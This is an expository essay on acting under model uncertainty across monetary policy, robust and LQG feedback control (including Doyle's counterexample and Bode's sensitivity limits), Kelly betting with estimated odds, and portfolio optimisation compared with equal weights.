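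An outside observer may be unable to detect robustness. In one of Hansen and Sargent's examples, a consumer who distrusts a forecast of future income saves more as a precaution. A consumer who trusts the forecast would save exactly the same amount if they were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9995 per period instead of 0.9971.

### Choosing the distance

The size of the allowed distortion determines how far the robust policy departs from the ordinary one, but it is hard to choose. Barlevy illustrates the difficulty with a hiker lost in a forest who knows that a straight road lies exactly one mile away but not in which direction. Walking a mile and then circling the starting point could take 7.28 miles, while the best maximin route guarantees reaching the road within about 6.4. The hiker can work out this route because the set of possible roads is known, but a central bank has no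 comparable knowledge of which models to consider.

One way to set the distance is to include only models that the available data could not easily rule out. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses *detection error probabilities*, which measure how often a statistical test would pick the wrong one of two models. Suppose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 5, and the alternative model adds 2 to each shock. The best test picks the wrong model about 19% of the time with 20 years of data, and about 4% with 80 years.

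If the bank guards against any constant distortion for which the error rate is at least 10%, it should allow for distortions of up to 2.9 with 20 years of data and up to 1.4 with 80 years. It therefore becomes less cautious as it gathers more data. The choice of 10% is still a judgement, and the calculation offers little protection against a change in the economy that has no precedent in the data.

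Lars Svensson objects that the models at the edge of the set, which determine the policy, may be extremely unlikely. Barlevy replies that the method is for policymakers who cannot assign probabilities and so have no basis for calling the worst case unlikely. Christopher Sims thinks they should assign subjective probabilities anyway. He points out that maximin can violate the *sure-thing principle*, according to which, if someone would prefer an action whichever event occurred, they should also prefer it before knowing which will occur. Barlevy regards the choice between these approaches as a matter of taste.

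Sims does see a use for robust control as a check on beliefs. In the example above, choosing a penalty of 3 leads to the same action as forecasting a gap of 12, so the bank can ask whether it finds that forecast credible. If it does not, a larger penalty is appropriate. This gives the distance a concrete meaning, but it requires the kind of judgement about likelihood that robust control was supposed to avoid. Hansen and Sargent's later paper *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates doubts about the prior from the concern that the models themselves are misspecified.

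### How central bankers have used these results

Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, turned Brainard's result into practical advice. As *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports, he suggested that policymakers work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, a Bank of England article, describes research by the bank's staff on whether Brainard's argument could justify slower or smoother changes in interest rates. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, adds that if information arrives slowly, attenuation could also explain why interest rates tend to move in one direction for long periods. But he notes that later research has found many exceptions to Brainard's principle.

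Ben Bernanke cited exceptions to Brainard's caution when he was chairman of the Federal Reserve. He said in 2007 that worrying about worst cases may lead policymakers to respond more strongly to shocks, and in 2008 that Brainard's caution is not always appropriate.

In August 2022, when euro area inflation was far above the 2% target, Isabel Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, contrasted caution with determination in her Jackson Hole speech, *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*. She identified determination with robust control and recommended it even at the risk of lower growth and higher unemployment.

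Schnabel named two cases in which Brainard's principle breaks down. One occurs when interest rates are close to their lower bound, the level below which a central bank cannot usefully cut them. A bank that cuts slowly may run out of room if the economy weakens further, and acting promptly reduces that risk. The other occurs when it is uncertain how persistent inflation will be. She said that most central bankers had underestimated the persistence of inflation over the previous year and a half. She also cited Carl Walsh, who had argued at Jackson Hole in 2003 that central banks should assume inflation is persistent because underestimating its persistence does more harm than overestimating it.

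The argument from persistence doesn't depend on robust control, since minimising the average loss also led to a stronger response in Barlevy's model of persistent shocks.

In Barlevy's single-period version of Giannoni's model, the danger that lowering inflation will greatly reduce output leads the bank to tolerate more inflation. Schnabel drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger in her speech, arguing that the bank should act early, before high inflation became entrenched in expectations and removing it required an even larger loss of output. She noted that consumers' average expectation for inflation three years ahead had risen from 3% to almost 5% within a year. Her conclusion depends on early tightening keeping expectations down, which is an empirical claim that worst-case reasoning cannot establish.

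Brainard's reason for caution still applies when persistence is uncertain. If ρ is again equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and the policy's effect has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, uncertainty about the effect lowers the best response from 0.82 to 0.66. That is below the 0.7 that a bank would choose if it ignored both kinds of uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the effect is less than about 0.41, the best response is above 0.7. Whether a bank facing both kinds of uncertainty should do more or less therefore depends on how large each one is, and Schnabel gave no estimate of either.

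## Optimal feedback controllers with no safety margin

If inflation is still above target after a central bank raises interest rates, the bank can raise them again. Engineers call this *feedback*, which means measuring the results of earlier actions and using them to choose the next one. Feedback automatically corrects many errors in a model, but it can also make them grow, because a correction that is too strong creates a new error for the next correction to act on.

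Suppose someone adjusts a shower once a minute, believing that one turn of the tap warms the water by one degree. Each time, they try to correct the whole gap between the actual and desired temperatures. If a turn really warms the water by m degrees, each correction multiplies the gap by 1 − m. The first correction closes the gap if m is 1, but if m is 2.1, the water swings between too hot and too cold, and the gap grows by 10% a minute.

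A system is *stable* if such deviations die away. The *gain*, m, is the strength of the response to a command. The *gain margin*, a form of slack, is how far the real gain may differ from the modelled one before control becomes unstable. This bather can tolerate a gain of up to 2. A bather who corrects only half the gap each time can tolerate a gain of up to 4, but takes longer to reach the right temperature.

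Engineers call the system they are controlling, such as an aircraft, the *plant*. Some plants are unstable without feedback, like a stick balanced on a palm. For these plants, the controller's gain has a lower limit too, because a correction that is too weak doesn't stop the stick from falling.

### Exact and noisy measurements

The *state* of a plant is the set of quantities that determine how it will move next, such as the angle and speed of the stick. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the optimal controller for a plant with linear laws of motion and a quadratic cost, if it receives exact measurements of the whole state. Its margins are large for any such plant. Postlethwaite (2000) explains in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that the real gain can rise without limit or fall by half. The loop also tolerates an extra delay of up to a sixth of a cycle (a phase margin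 of 60 degrees).

The guarantee covers errors in the response to commands, but not every error in the plant's own dynamics. Holmberg's *Comments on “A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators”* discusses an example by Zhang and Fu in which an LQR has an arbitrarily small margin against changes in the plant. Zhang and Fu proposed a remedy, but Holmberg found that it fails to stabilise even the plant it was designed for.

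Exact measurements of the whole state are rare, so the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller works from noisy measurements of part of it. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements, and the controller uses the estimate as if it were exact. Certainty equivalence makes this combination optimal, but it does not inherit the regulator's guaranteed margins.

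### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that it inherits no guaranteed margin at all. The abstract consists of three words: "There are none." His example has two states, x₁ and x₂, and a control u:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

A prime marks a rate of change. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The real gain is m, and the controller's model sets it to 1. The controller receives only y. The terms w and v are random noise with intensities σ and 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q leads to tighter control. A larger σ makes the filter give more weight to new measurements and less to its predictions.

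The optimal control is −f times the sum of the two estimated states. The filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the measurement and its prediction. Doyle's formulas for these two numbers are

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The plant and the filter together are stable if every root of the following polynomial has a negative real part:

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (6 − 2d − 2f + df)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df

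This requires every coefficient to be positive. The real gain appears only in the last two, which give the conditions

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10. The conditions allow the real gain to be at most 1% too high or 8% too low. They are necessary but not sufficient, and the complete stability test reduces the 8% to about 7%. An LQR with exact measurements and the same f would stabilise this plant at any gain above 0.2.

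The margin is tiny because the last coefficient, which equals 101 − 100m with these weights, is a small positive difference between two large numbers, as in the PILOT4 constraint. If the real gain m is 1.02, the coefficient is −1, and deviations eventually double about every 16 units of time.

Demanding more performance makes the cancellation more delicate. The table applies the complete stability test to larger weights, with q and σ equal.

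| Weights q and σ | f and d | Gain may be too high by | Gain may be too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 60 | 10 | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 0.09% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.01% | 0.95% |

Doyle pointed out that engineers often raised these weights in the belief that this would make a design less sensitive to errors.

An LQG design includes a full probability distribution for both kinds of noise and minimises the expected cost, but it treats the gain as certain. The noise terms don't adequately represent an error in the gain, because the noise w is the same whatever the controller does, while the effect of a gain error grows with the control action, as in Brainard's problem. The filter also uses the wrong gain to predict the effect of each action, so its estimates contain errors that depend on the controller's latest actions.

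### Designing for errors in the model

Doyle suggested designing the filter for imaginary noise in addition to the real noise. Suppose q and σ are still 60, and the designer adds imaginary noise of intensity 100 where the control enters the plant. The controller then tolerates a gain up to 9% too high or 26% too low. If the original model is exactly right, this design raises the average cost by about 64%.

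A more direct method is to give the gain a probability distribution and minimise the expected cost over it. Robotics engineers call this *domain randomisation*. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyse it for plants with exact measurements in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. They note that the expected cost is infinite if there is a positive probability that the controller fails to stabilise the plant. If the gain in Doyle's example could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05, minimising the expected cost would therefore rule out his controller, however well it performed near 1.

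The result depends on where the distribution of the gain ends. With a normal distribution, every fixed controller would have an infinite expected cost, because the distribution gives some probability to gains near zero, where control has too little effect to stabilise the plant. The designer therefore has to choose which gains to consider, as they would when using maximin.

*H-infinity* design, the kind of robust control that Hansen and Sargent adapted for economics, protects against a wider class of errors. An LQG controller minimises the average effect of noise over all frequencies, whereas an H-infinity controller limits the largest amplification at any frequency. If the loop amplifies disturbances by at most γ, it stays stable under any unmodelled effect that returns a disturbance smaller than 1/γ times the signals that caused it. The designer needs to know only how large the effect can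 be.

Suppose a plant has one state, x, with x′ = x + u + w, and the controller measures x exactly and sets u = −kx. The cost is the average of x² + u². Among disturbances w of size 1, a constant one has the largest effect. It moves x to 1/(k − 1) and u to −k/(k − 1), so γ = √(1 + k²)/(k − 1).

| k | Largest amplification γ | Tolerated size of unmodelled effects | Increase in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
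| 2.41 (LQR) | 1.85 | 0.54 | none |
| 3.30 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 7% |
| 6.39 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 61% |

No choice of k lowers γ to 1, and the average cost grows without limit as γ approaches 1. As in the one-period example with the penalty θ, guarding against the worst disturbance here makes the controller more aggressive. The designer must still choose how much average performance to give up for protection, and a design for particular uncertain quantities is also hard to compute. Fujinami and colleagues observe that the computation is hard even for linear plants with exact measurements, whereas domain randomisation can in principle extend to nonlinear plants.

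### Limits that apply to every controller

Doyle's plant can have a much larger margin with a different controller, but some limits apply to every design. They concern the *sensitivity* S at each frequency, which is the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode found a conservation law for it. In the version that covers unstable plants,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (p₁ + p₂ + …)

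where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upward and the p's are the growth rates of the unstable motions. The law applies to stable loops whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

For a stable plant and controller, the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction in sensitivity at some frequencies requires an increase at others that is equal on a logarithmic scale. For an unstable plant, the increases must exceed the reductions. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compares the control engineer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

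A high peak in the sensitivity means a small margin. If the peak is M, the gain can safely rise by a factor of at least M/(M − 1) (Grauer, 2025, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*). Doyle's controller with both weights at 60 has a peak of 101, which gives a factor of 1.01 and matches the 1% found above.

Spreading the excess sensitivity thinly over high frequencies would make its peak negligible only if the plant followed its model precisely at those frequencies, and Stein points out that real plants don't. He calls the range over which the model can be trusted the *available bandwidth*, Ω. If the sensitivity is equally high across that range and 1 beyond it, Bode's law gives a peak of M = exp(πp/Ω) for a plant with one unstable motion, so halving the available bandwidth squares the peak.

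The formula explains why short sticks are hard to balance. If the weight is at the top, a stick of length L falls with growth rate √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein puts the bandwidth of a human balancer at about 2 cycles per second (12.6 radians per second). The lowest possible peak is then about 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.2 at 30 centimetres and 12 at 10 centimetres.

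In some conditions the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as unstable as the 30-centimetre stick, with a growth rate of 6 per second. Stein took its available bandwidth to be 40 radians per second and required good performance up to 3 radians per second. These figures raise the formula's value to exp((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7. A peak of 1.3 would have guaranteed the usual military requirement of a 45-degree phase margin, but Stein's best design achieved only 35 degrees. The design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, and the aircraft flew only because it was exempted from the requirement.

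Grauer, an engineer at NASA, used detailed models of the X-29 to confirm Stein's general conclusions, but disputed his explanation for the available bandwidth of 40 radians per second. Stein had attributed it partly to bending of the aircraft's structure, which according to Grauer starts at about 70 radians per second. If the available bandwidth were 70, the lowest possible peak would be about 1.4, close to the requirement. The limit, though exact for a given bandwidth, therefore depends on an estimate. Grauer did the analysis because a newer supersonic aircraft, the X-59, also had trouble meeting the usual margins.

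Stein adds that stability can fail for large disturbances even with good margins, because control surfaces have limited range and speed. If x′ = x + u and u must stay between −1 and 1, no controller can bring x back down once it is above 1. He cites reports that a Saab Gripen prototype crashed in 1989 because its controller became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

### When trusting the estimates is better

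Engineers usually estimate a plant's parameters from data, and may then design the optimal controller as if the estimates were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) shows that if the errors are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost of doing this is at most Cε², where C depends on the plant. The result holds for both LQR and LQG. For an earlier robust method by Dean and colleagues, the bound on the extra cost was proportional to ε, which is weaker for small errors.

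Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. With 100 times as much data, the bound on the extra cost falls by a factor of 100 for the controller that treats the estimates as exact, but only a factor of 10 for the robust one. However, the guarantee for the first controller requires much smaller errors, and Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when errors are moderate.

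The paper reconciles its result with Doyle's by noting that both C and the permitted error depend on the plant. Doyle's example with both weights set to 60 shows how the two results can both hold. The table compares the cost of his controller with that of the best controller for the real gain.

| Real gain too high by | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.9% | 29% |
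| 0.99% | 340% |
| 1% | unlimited |

Doubling the error from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly quadruples the extra cost, as the square law predicts, but the cost rises much faster as the gain nears the stability limit. When the model is right, the design with imaginary noise has a 64% higher cost than Doyle's controller. It has a lower cost only when the gain is more than about 0.95% too high. An engineer should therefore use Doyle's controller if sure that the error is below 0.5%, but not if an error of 2% seems possible.

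With little data, trusting the estimate can fail even when the measurements are exact. In an example by Fujinami and colleagues, a plant's state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, and the cost function heavily penalises control effort. A controller designed for an estimated factor of 1.01 subtracts 4.2% of the current state at each step, so the state still grows by about 0.8% per step. A controller designed for a factor of 1.10 would stabilise the plant at 29% above the minimum cost. But if the true factor were 1.01, that controller's cost would be 2.65 times the minimum.

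Fujinami and colleagues also narrowed the gap that Mania and colleagues had found. They proved that the extra cost of a robust controller falls as 1/N too, although their bound on it can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. Domain randomisation, with a distribution that narrows as data accumulate, matches the rate of a controller designed as if the estimates were exact. In their simulations of a plant with three states, robust control and domain randomisation both stabilised the plant with less data than that controller needed, and domain randomisation later converged faster than robust control. They have not proved that domain randomisation needs less data to stabilise a plant, and their theory assumes that the model can describe the real plant.

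Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues return to plants with noisy, partial measurements in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026). They prove a lower limit on the performance lost, relative to the optimal controller, by any method that turns a fixed set of data into a linear controller. With plenty of data, designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact keeps the loss within a constant factor of that limit, provided the controller stabilises the plant.

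The limit can be very high for fragile plants. Lee and colleagues study a version of Doyle's example in which the gain is unknown and a single number, σ, sets both the penalty on control effort and the variance of the measurement noise. As σ approaches zero, the extra cost from a given small error in the gain grows as σ^(−3/2), while the data remain about equally informative about the gain. If σ is made 100 times smaller, even the best method therefore needs about 1,000 times as much data to keep the extra cost the same.

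## Investing on estimated returns

Investors, like engineers who design a controller from data, have to act on estimates, but financial data are much noisier. They must decide how much to stake on a favourable bet, or how to divide their money among many assets. Each problem has a formula that gives the best answer when the probabilities are known, but in practice investors put estimates into it.

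### How much to stake

Suppose a bettor repeatedly stakes a fraction f of current wealth on an even-money bet that wins with probability p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If p is above one half, staking everything gives the highest average wealth. But the first loss ruins that bettor, and the high average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the average logarithm of wealth instead. Over a long series of n bets, the share of wins settles near p, so wealth grows by a factor of roughly exp(ng), where

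g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so the *Kelly stake* is f = 2p − 1. This equals the *edge*, e, the average profit per unit staked. A bettor with a 0.60 chance of winning has an edge of 0.2 and should stake 20% of their wealth on each bet. Their wealth then grows by about 2.0% per bet.

For small stakes, ln(1 + f) is close to f − f²/2, which gives

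g ≈ ef − f²/2

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) uses the same parabola to study bettors who act on perceived probabilities. If a bettor stakes a fraction c of the Kelly amount, then f = ce and the growth rate is

g ≈ (e²/2) × c(2 − c)

The maximum, at c = 1, is e²/2. Half the Kelly stake gives 75% of the maximum growth, and double the Kelly stake gives none. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends that bettors who may have overestimated their edge stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is called *fractional Kelly*. Its example stakes two thirds of the Kelly amount on a bet with a 0.52 chance of winning. By the formula, that stake gives 89% of the maximum growth.

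The table gives the growth per bet from the exact formula for several stakes and true chances of winning.

| Stake | True chance 0.60 | True chance 0.55 | True chance 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | −0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| 30% | 1.5% | −1.6% | −4.7% |
| 40% | −0.2% | −4.5% | −8.7% |

A bettor who believes the chance of winning is 0.60 when it is really 0.55 stakes 20% of their money and gets no growth. Half that stake would have earned 0.5% per bet, the most that a 0.55 chance allows.

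The growth curve has a smooth peak, so a stake that is too large or too small by d reduces growth by only about d²/2. But growth is low even at the peak. With an edge of 0.1 it is at most 0.5%, and overestimating the edge by 0.1 eliminates all of it. An error therefore does little harm only if it is small compared with the edge, and most edges in betting and investing are small.

### When doubt about the odds matters

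In a single even-money bet, the best stake depends only on the mean of p, so uncertainty about p doesn't reduce it. This is because the growth formula is linear in p, and averaging it over any distribution of p gives the same result as using the mean. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the best stake is 20%, the same as if p were known to be 0.6. Brainard's policymaker, by contrast, chooses a smaller dose when the effect of policy is uncertain, because that uncertainty adds variance to the result. Uncertainty about p adds no variance to the bet, which is won with probability 0.6 and lost with probability 0.4 in either case.

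The essay *Never Go Full Kelly* argues that uncertainty about p, the probability of winning, lowers the best stake, though it notes that a Bayesian's posterior for a single event is one number. The argument draws on *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, in which Baker and McHale (2013) study how well the Kelly formula performs when bettors put raw estimates into it. They show that shrinking the stake improves the results and confirm this with simulations and tennis betting data.

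The parabola shows why. Suppose estimates of the edge average to the true edge e but have variance s², and the bettor stakes k times the estimate. The average growth is then

ke² − ½k²(e² + s²)

and the best k is e²/(e² + s²), the same factor by which Brainard's policymaker reduces the dose. Errors make the stake vary from one estimate to the next, and the variation costs growth because the curve bends downward.

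Suppose one side's true chance of winning is 0.55, and the bettor estimates it from 100 past results, backing the other side whenever the estimate is below one half. The estimated edge has a standard deviation of about 0.1, as large as the true edge, so the best fraction k of the Kelly stake is about one half. Betting the full Kelly stake gives no growth on average, while betting half the Kelly stake gives about 0.25% per bet. With 1,000 past results, the best k rises to about 0.91.

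This k depends on the true edge, which the bettor doesn't know, so Baker and McHale compare several ways of estimating it. *Modified Kelly Criteria* applies decision theory to the same problem and finds that the recommended stake can depend strongly on how one measures the loss from a wrong stake. In the cases it studies, the recommended stake is always below the Kelly amount.

A bettor with a prior can make the correction before using the Kelly formula. If the bookmaker's odds are right on average, true edges are centred on zero, and an estimate of 0.60 on an even-money bet should shrink toward 0.50. If the estimation errors are as large as the real variation in edges, the posterior mean is 0.55 and the stake is 10%. Morse shows that, for any odds, if a bettor takes a weighted average of their own probability and the one implied by the bookmaker's odds, with weight k on their own, the Kelly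 formula gives exactly k times the original stake.

Half Kelly therefore gives the same stake as full Kelly for a bettor who trusts the bookmaker's probability as much as their own. A bettor who averages the two probabilities and then halves the stake corrects twice for the same doubt.

Without such a correction, bettors will tend to overestimate their edge, because they bet when their own estimate looks better than the odds, which selects for optimistic errors. Choosing the highest of any set of estimates has the same effect. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) compared several ways of allowing for errors in a statistical model's probability estimates. A robust optimisation method staked much less than the ordinary Kelly formula and earned the highest returns.

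Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, make the opposite complaint. They compare the best stake for an assumed distribution of returns with the best stake for a sample drawn from it, and find many cases where the first is much smaller. If possible losses have no limit, the Kelly stake can even be zero, because any stake carries some chance of losing everything, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The controllers had a similar problem, because their expected cost was infinite under a normal distribution of the gain. A sample of returns contains no such extreme losses, so it favours a larger stake. Whether the larger stake is wise depends on whether the extreme losses are a real danger or only a by-product of a distribution chosen for convenience.

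### Samuelson's objection

Even when the odds are known perfectly, maximising growth is only one possible goal. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for years that it suits only people whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. He made the case almost entirely in words of one syllable in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (Samuelson, 1979). In a passage quoted in rivershedge's *some random thoughts on growth optimal* (2021), he says that a large number of bets "will not (say it again, not) make me change my mind".

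Someone whose utility is −1/wealth shows what he meant. Such a person is more risk-averse than Kelly's bettor and wants the average of 1/wealth to be low. With a 0.60 chance of winning and the full Kelly stake, one bet multiplies that average by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1

so betting gives this person no benefit, however many bets they make. Half the Kelly stake multiplies the average by 0.99 each time. After 100 bets, the person values the half-Kelly prospect as highly as a guaranteed 2.8 times their initial wealth, and the full Kelly prospect only as highly as the wealth they started with. Their best stake is 10.1%. Someone whose utility is the square root of wealth is less risk-averse than Kelly's bettor and would stake 38%.

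Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, joked in a 2016 book that his own wealth would eventually exceed Samuelson's and stay ahead forever, which is consistent with Samuelson's claim. In the same bet, full Kelly has about a 70% chance of being ahead of half Kelly after 100 rounds and about 94% after 1,000. But there is a 3% chance of winning 50 or fewer of the first 100 rounds, in which case the full Kelly bettor loses at least 87% of their wealth and the half Kelly bettor at least 39%. Full Kelly is less likely to be behind after more rounds, but a risk-averse person can still care enough about the remaining bad outcomes to prefer the smaller stake.

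Risk aversion also makes doubt about the odds matter over many bets. Suppose a bettor must fix the stake in advance for 100 bets that all have the same unknown chance of winning, equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Kelly's bettor still stakes 20%. For the person with utility −1/wealth, the best stake falls from 10.1% to 3.7%, because losses would accumulate over the whole series if the chance were 0.5.

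### Small errors and extreme portfolios

Choosing among assets raises the same issues with many more estimates. Investors usually work with *excess returns*, meaning returns above a safe interest rate, and call the standard deviation of returns *volatility*. In the model that Markowitz published in 1952, an investor who puts a fraction x of their wealth into one asset with expected excess return μ and volatility σ maximises

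μx − ½γσ²x²

where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 1 this is the Kelly parabola, and with γ = 2 the best holding is half as large. With several assets, the model also uses the correlations between their returns.

For two assets with equal volatility and correlation ρ, the weight of the first in the best portfolio is

(μ₁ − ρμ₂) / ((1 − ρ)(μ₁ + μ₂))

Suppose ρ is 0.95 and the estimated excess returns are 8% and 7%. The formula puts 180% of the money into the first asset and −80% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it (*short selling*) to buy more of the first. If the second estimate rises by one percentage point, both weights become 50%.

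The financial researcher Richard Michaud described this behaviour in 1989, and critics have since called optimisers "error maximisers". According to *When Michaud Optimization Fails*, he objected that optimised portfolios are unstable and ambiguous in practice. He later proposed *resampling*, which uses simulated data to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

Extreme weights don't necessarily cause extreme losses. Investors often judge a portfolio by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average excess return divided by its volatility. If both assets have a volatility of 20%, the example gives the following results.

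| True excess returns | Sharpe ratio, 180% and −80% | Sharpe ratio, 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 7%, as estimated | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 8% and 8% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 7% and 8% | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The optimised portfolio gains about 0.03 if the estimates are right and loses about the same if the assets are equally good. The weights swing so widely because the assets are nearly identical, so large changes in the weights make only a small difference to the result. The danger grows when an investor must estimate the returns on dozens of assets, because the losses add up.

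### Optimisation against equal weights

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested whether optimisation does better in practice than the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets. They compared the rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns, including sectors of the US stock market, national stock indices and US shares grouped by size and value. The models included the plain Markowitz portfolio, versions that shrink the estimates or ban short selling, and the *minimum-variance* portfolio, which ignores expected returns and uses only volatilities and correlations.

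The draft *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) tests a model by estimating its inputs each month from the previous 120 months of data, then recording the resulting portfolio's return over the following month. It gives these monthly Sharpe ratios for the plain Markowitz portfolio, first with the whole dataset available in advance and then in this test.

| Dataset | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz in the test | Equal weights |
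|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National indices | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares and four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Optimisation with perfect estimates would have doubled or tripled the Sharpe ratio of equal weights on two of these datasets, but with real estimates it did worse than equal weights on all of them. In the industry data, the weights calculated with hindsight ranged from −322% to 145%, while those calculated from real estimates reached almost −3.8 million percent. This is partly because the test scaled each portfolio's holdings to add up to 100%, which inflates them when their sum is close to zero. But the results were similar when the investor could also hold the safe asset.

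None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights. Shrinking the expected returns helped only slightly, because the shrunken portfolios were still much closer to the plain Markowitz ones than to the portfolios chosen with hindsight. The best-performing models ignored expected returns and restricted short selling. The minimum-variance portfolio with no short selling had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on four of the six datasets in the draft's tables, but usually by too little to rule out chance.

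### How much data would be enough

The draft also calculates how much data the plain Markowitz portfolio needs. If volatilities and correlations are known, the calculation is short. An average over M months has an error whose variance is 1/M times the variance of a monthly return. Each asset therefore adds 1/(2γM) to the average loss, however volatile it is, and N assets cost N/(2γM). Equal weights avoid this loss but give up the difference between the best attainable Sharpe ratio, S, and their own, S₁. That costs (S² − S₁²)/(2γ). The Markowitz portfolio therefore wins only if

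M > N / (S² − S₁²)

For the US stock market, the draft uses monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12. The difference between their squares is 0.0081, so 25 assets require about 3,100 months of data and 50 assets about 6,200. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Estimating volatilities and correlations as well raises the requirement, but most of it comes from estimating expected returns.

According to Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the claim that an investor with fifty funds needs about 500 years of data for optimisation to beat equal weights. Collins thinks the underlying research is more complicated. The amount of data needed depends heavily on how close equal weights already are to the best portfolio. If the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and the equally weighted one has 0.2, the formula gives only about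 208 months for 25 assets.

The draft's simulations show the other extreme. All the simulated assets depended on one common factor, so the slack in equal weights made little difference. With 50 assets, equal weights had a Sharpe ratio of 0.1466 against a possible 0.1477, and the plain Markowitz portfolio would have needed 158,043 months of data, more than 13,000 years, to overtake them. When DeMiguel and colleagues made the individual assets much more volatile, the Sharpe ratio of equal weights with ten assets fell from 0.136 to 0.084, and 360 months of data were enough for the Markowitz portfolio to overtake them.

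### The defence of optimisation

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the inputs were at fault. If annual volatility is 20%, the average of ten years of returns has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, as large as a typical excess return on shares. The standard error is 8.9 points with five years of returns and still 2.8 with fifty. An investor who extrapolates such averages may conclude that shares will do worse than bonds merely because they did so recently.

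Kritzman and colleagues built more than 50,000 optimised portfolios from 13 datasets without assuming any forecasting skill. Reasonable Deviations' *In Defense of Optimisation* lists three ways they set expected returns: giving every asset the same expected return, which leads to the minimum-variance portfolio; assigning each asset a long-run risk premium; and averaging all the data available so far. The optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights out of sample. White reports that the researchers called the equal-weight (1/N) rule "a capitulation to cynicism".

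The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both found that averages over short periods make poor forecasts, and that ignoring expected returns works better than estimating them badly. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated their case under the same title and blamed five-year extrapolations for the earlier results. But DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years of data in their main tests, and also tried a window that kept growing, which improved the optimised portfolios only slightly.

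The choice of assets may account for some of the difference. In Benefits Canada's *Can We Trust Portfolio Optimization?*, Turkington cites the assumption that shares will outperform bonds as basic knowledge that short samples can contradict. Investors have many more well-founded priors like this about shares, bonds and other asset classes than about ten industries. Equal weights also suit ten similar industries better than they suit a mixture of shares and bonds.

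*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimisation and gain from considering more assets. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) argues for fewer assets when investors must estimate the parameters. By the formula above, another asset is worth adding if it raises S² by more than 1/M, or about 0.008 with 120 months of data. Skilled forecasters need a smaller increase, because their errors are smaller than those of a historical average.

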